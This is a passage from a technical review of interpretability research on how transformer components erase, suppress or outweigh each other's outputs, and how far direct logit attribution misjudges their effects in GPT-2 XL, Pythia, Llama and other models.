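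D is the combined DLA score of the ablated heads. R is the reduction in opposition from copy-suppression heads, B is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the new normalization scale.

In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten retrieval heads with the highest DLA scores lowered the logit difference by 0.97 less than those scores alone would suggest. Copy-suppression heads, which lowered the intact model's logit difference by 0.41, accounted for 0.32 of this gap because the ablation weakened their effect. Other components accounted for 0.51, and normalization for most of the remaining 0.14. Copy suppression differs from the erasure found in GELU-4L because it lowers the logit of a particular word, while the six heads in GELU-4L cancel one head's output whatever word it favours.

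The size of the gap depended on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where the ablated heads had a combined DLA score of 0.5:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in the intact model | about 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Combined DLA score of the ablated heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Offset by weaker copy suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Offset by other components and normalization | about 0.18 | about 0.07 |
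| Change in the logit difference | rise of about 0.05 | fall of about 0.38 |

In the 12-billion-parameter model, the DLA scores overstated the loss by about a third. In the smallest model, removing heads with the same combined score made the model favour the correct name slightly more.

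## How common erasure is in larger models, and what is known of GPT-2 XL

Janiak and colleagues found strong erasure of one head's output in a four-layer model with 32 heads, and they left open whether it also happens in other components and larger models. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 48 layers with 25 heads each. There is no known test of whether one of those heads erases another's output. Studies of larger models mostly measure whole layers or single neurons, so they provide only indirect evidence about individual heads.

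### Drowning out old content in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold over those 36 layers (1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9). At least part of this growth comes from the weights. The matrices that turn what a head reads into what it writes grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. In layers 30 to 43, the MLP outputs also grow with depth when the inputs are random vectors of a fixed size.

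One explanation is that later layers drown out old content by writing new content on a larger scale, because this doesn't require the precision that cancelling the old content would. Each layer reads the stream only after normalization, so if an earlier head wrote a vector v, a later head receives roughly v/σ and would have to multiply it by −σ to cancel v exactly. But the head's weights are fixed, while σ changes from text to text. A head whose weights suit σ = 10 would remove only 83% of v when σ is 12, and would overshoot by 25% when σ is 8.

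This remains a conjecture. Approximate cancellation may be good enough, and it is easier if σ is predictable. In some EleutherAI models, the stream gets shorter across some layers, which can happen only if those layers write partly against what is already there. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to work almost as well with a constant divisor in place of the varying σ. Growth in the stream does not rule out erasure, because the stream as a whole can lengthen while a few heads remove one particular vector.

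Drowning out lowers a head's DLA score, but erasure does not. For example, an early head's output might favour token A over token B by 2 logits if the stream kept the scale it had at layer 5. If the scale then grows 4.9 times and nothing erases the output, DLA gives the head a score of about 0.4, which already includes the dilution, and the head's projection ratio stays at 1. If the output were erased instead, the score would stay at 2, as in the earlier worked example.

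If new content in GPT-2 XL mostly outweighs old content instead of erasing it, early components should tend to have small DLA scores. DLA would then be more likely to underrate early components that act through later layers than to overrate components whose output has been erased.

### Layers that write against the residual stream

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output with the residual stream it was added to, using cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. They took a negative value to mean that the layer erases features, zero to mean that it writes new ones and a positive value to mean that it strengthens existing ones.

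The main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The similarity was near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. Most of the remaining layers in the first half tended to erase. The sign changed sharply around the middle of the model, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already in the stream.

This suggests that writing against existing content is a normal part of processing in a large model. The measure does not show which earlier component wrote the content that a layer removes, because it compares the layer's output with the sum of everything written so far. Csordás and colleagues also point out that it misses new features that a layer writes while erasing others, and that this interpretation may not hold well when many features share the same dimensions.

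In another experiment, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers, although second-half layers mattered about as much for the final prediction as earlier ones. A late layer's direct effect, which DLA measures, should therefore be fairly close to its total effect. This fits the finding by McGrath and colleagues that the two agree well only in late layers. Skipping a layer in the first half, where most of the erasing happens, changed the outputs of later layers much more.

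### Adjacent layers that partly reverse each other

A more specific test, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025), measured the cosine similarity between the outputs of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of adjacent layers tended to point in opposing directions, with an average similarity of about −0.2 and lowest values around −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly at right angles to each other or pointed in similar directions.

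A similarity of −0.2 is far from what chance would produce for vectors with thousands of entries. When Patrawala and colleagues paired one layer's output with the next layer's output on a different token in Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. But the effect is modest compared with GELU-4L, where the six erasing heads typically remove about nine-tenths of L0H2's output. If the two layers' outputs are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote.

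Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer responds to the first by multiplying the first layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before the second layer read it. The second layer's opposition to the output increased almost linearly with the factor. At a factor of 0, some layers, especially early ones, wrote in the same direction as the missing output. As with the counterweights, an ablation study would record that change as self-repair.

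The average also hides a good deal of selectivity. For a small change Δ in a layer's input, the layer's output changes by approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix of local slopes called the Jacobian. Patrawala and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2. If a direction has eigenvalue λ, adding one unit to the input along it changes the layer's output by λ units along the same direction:

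| Eigenvalue | What happens to the added unit |
|---|---|
| −1 | The layer cancels it completely |
| 0 | The layer leaves it as it was |
| 0.5 | The layer strengthens it by half |

They examined 50 cases in which a layer opposed the one before it. In each case they took the 50 directions that carried the most of the earlier layer's output, together a little over 15% of its variance, and measured how the later layer responded to small changes along them. The eigenvalues of this response clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the later layer fully reversed some directions and reinforced others. In 50 cases without opposition, they clustered around 0. Because the eigenvalues describe only small changes, they do not prove that the later layer removes everything written along the reversed directions.

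Most of the correction comes from MLPs, whose outputs tended to oppose those of the preceding MLP and attention layer. Attention layers' outputs also opposed those of earlier MLPs, but correlated positively with those of other attention layers.

Patrawala and colleagues doubt that the purpose is to free space, because content that the next layer removes is available to only one layer. They suggest instead that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. Consistent with this, opposition was more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary English words, and it increased with position in the text, but they did not test the idea directly. They also considered whether layers write too much because normalization hides the length of the stream, so that later layers have to correct the excess. This cannot be the whole explanation,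 because the effect persisted in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalization steps differently.

The two families without the effect were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, may explain its absence, but they did not test this either. They do not specify in their main text which of the four GPT-2 sizes they used, so the result cannot be counted as a test of GPT-2 XL.

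### Opposing contributions to the logits

Oskin looked for opposition in the logits of 18 models rather than in the residual stream. Twelve of the models came from other developers and had 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Across the models, the negative direct contributions of neurons and attention channels to the predicted token's logit totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. At that ratio, a net contribution of 2 logits is the sum of +16 from some components and −14 from others.

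That is a striking amount of cancellation, but it does not measure erasure, because two components can contribute with opposite signs even if neither reads the other's output. The count also treats each head as 64 separate channels, so some of the cancellation may occur within a single head and would not appear in an ordinary table of DLA scores for heads.

Oskin interprets most of the opposing contributions as overhead from moving information between layers and keeping the stream organized. In a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, one fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounted for 74% of a typical layer's output, and most of this was a rotation. This interpretation is compatible with some erasure, since rotating a vector reduces its component along its original direction.

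Oskin also tested whether the opposing components specifically suppress rival answers, using pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token still received a positive net push, and the components that pushed it down did so no more strongly than for any other token. Targeted suppression is therefore unlikely to explain most of the opposing contributions. The test doesn't rule out erasure of the kind found in GELU-4L, where the heads remove a vector whatever token it favours.

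A separate experiment measured how well a new vector survives to the end of the model. Oskin added a vector to the stream at a tenth of the positions and calculated the cosine similarity between that vector and the resulting change in the final stream. The similarity was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2. For vectors added before layer 11, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, depending on the kind of vector.

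An early vector can survive completely and still give a similarity of 0.11 if later layers write about nine times as much at right angles to it, so the low figure for early vectors may not indicate erasure. Oskin likewise attributes the low figure to later additions burying the early vector. A projection ratio would distinguish burial from erasure, because it would stay at 1 if the vector were only buried and would fall if later components erased it.

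Results from the same model give some support to the concern that DLA underrates early components. By direct score, the later half of the layers contributed about twice as much as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring components in the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. The GPT-2 model in Oskin's comparison is the smallest, with 124 million parameters, so this study does not establish what happens in GPT-2 XL either.

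### From whole layers to individual heads

The reversal between adjacent layers resembles the erasure in GELU-4L in one important way. In both cases a later component writes against an earlier output during normal processing, and does so less when that output is missing from its input. In other respects they are quite different:

| | GELU-4L | Five larger model families |
|---|---|---|
| Content removed | Most of one head's output | Part of a whole layer's output |
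| Components that remove it | Six attention heads | Mainly MLPs |
| Distance | Two layers later | The next layer |
| Dependence on the text | The erased output hardly depends on the words | Opposition varies with the token and its context |

The two effects may also appear at different points in training. GELU-4L learned to erase L0H2's output within 22 billion tokens. OLMo 7B showed no consistent reversal between adjacent layers at 5% of its training, after roughly 120 billion tokens, but showed one by 21%. The models differ too much in size for a strict comparison, but the difference in timing is another reason to doubt that the two effects are the same mechanism at different scales.

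The results for larger models therefore show that opposition is common, but not that heads often erase other heads' outputs. Small corrections by thousands of neurons could remove a fifth of a layer's output without erasing most of any one head's output. The DLA scores of individual heads would then somewhat overestimate their total effects, but would rarely be as misleading as L0H2's.

The absence of the effect in GPT-2 is equally inconclusive about whether later layers erase the outputs of individual heads. For example, a head might write a vector of length 1 while the rest of its layer writes a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. If a later layer removes 90% of the head's output and adds unrelated content of length 3, the similarity between the two layers' outputs is only −0.09, which misses the threshold of −0.1 that Patrawala and colleagues used for a correction. Slight agreement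 between the layers' other components would make the similarity positive. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 25 heads and an MLP, so a comparison of whole layers could easily miss strong erasure of one head.

Ahmad and colleagues come closer to studying individual components in larger models, though most of the counterweights they found are neurons. They also found that the weights partly predict how strongly two components interact. For each later component, they compared the direction the core neurons write in with the directions the component reads. Components tended to respond more steeply when these directions were more closely aligned, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. A similar comparison could help shortlist pairs of heads in GPT-2 XL, but it does not predict whether the later component opposes or reinforces the earlier one, and it misses effects on where a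 head attends.

The first step of the GELU-4L experiment would also take fairly little compute to repeat, because measuring how much of each head's output remains at the last layer requires only ordinary forward passes, even for GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads. Researchers would then need to block paths only for the heads whose output disappears.
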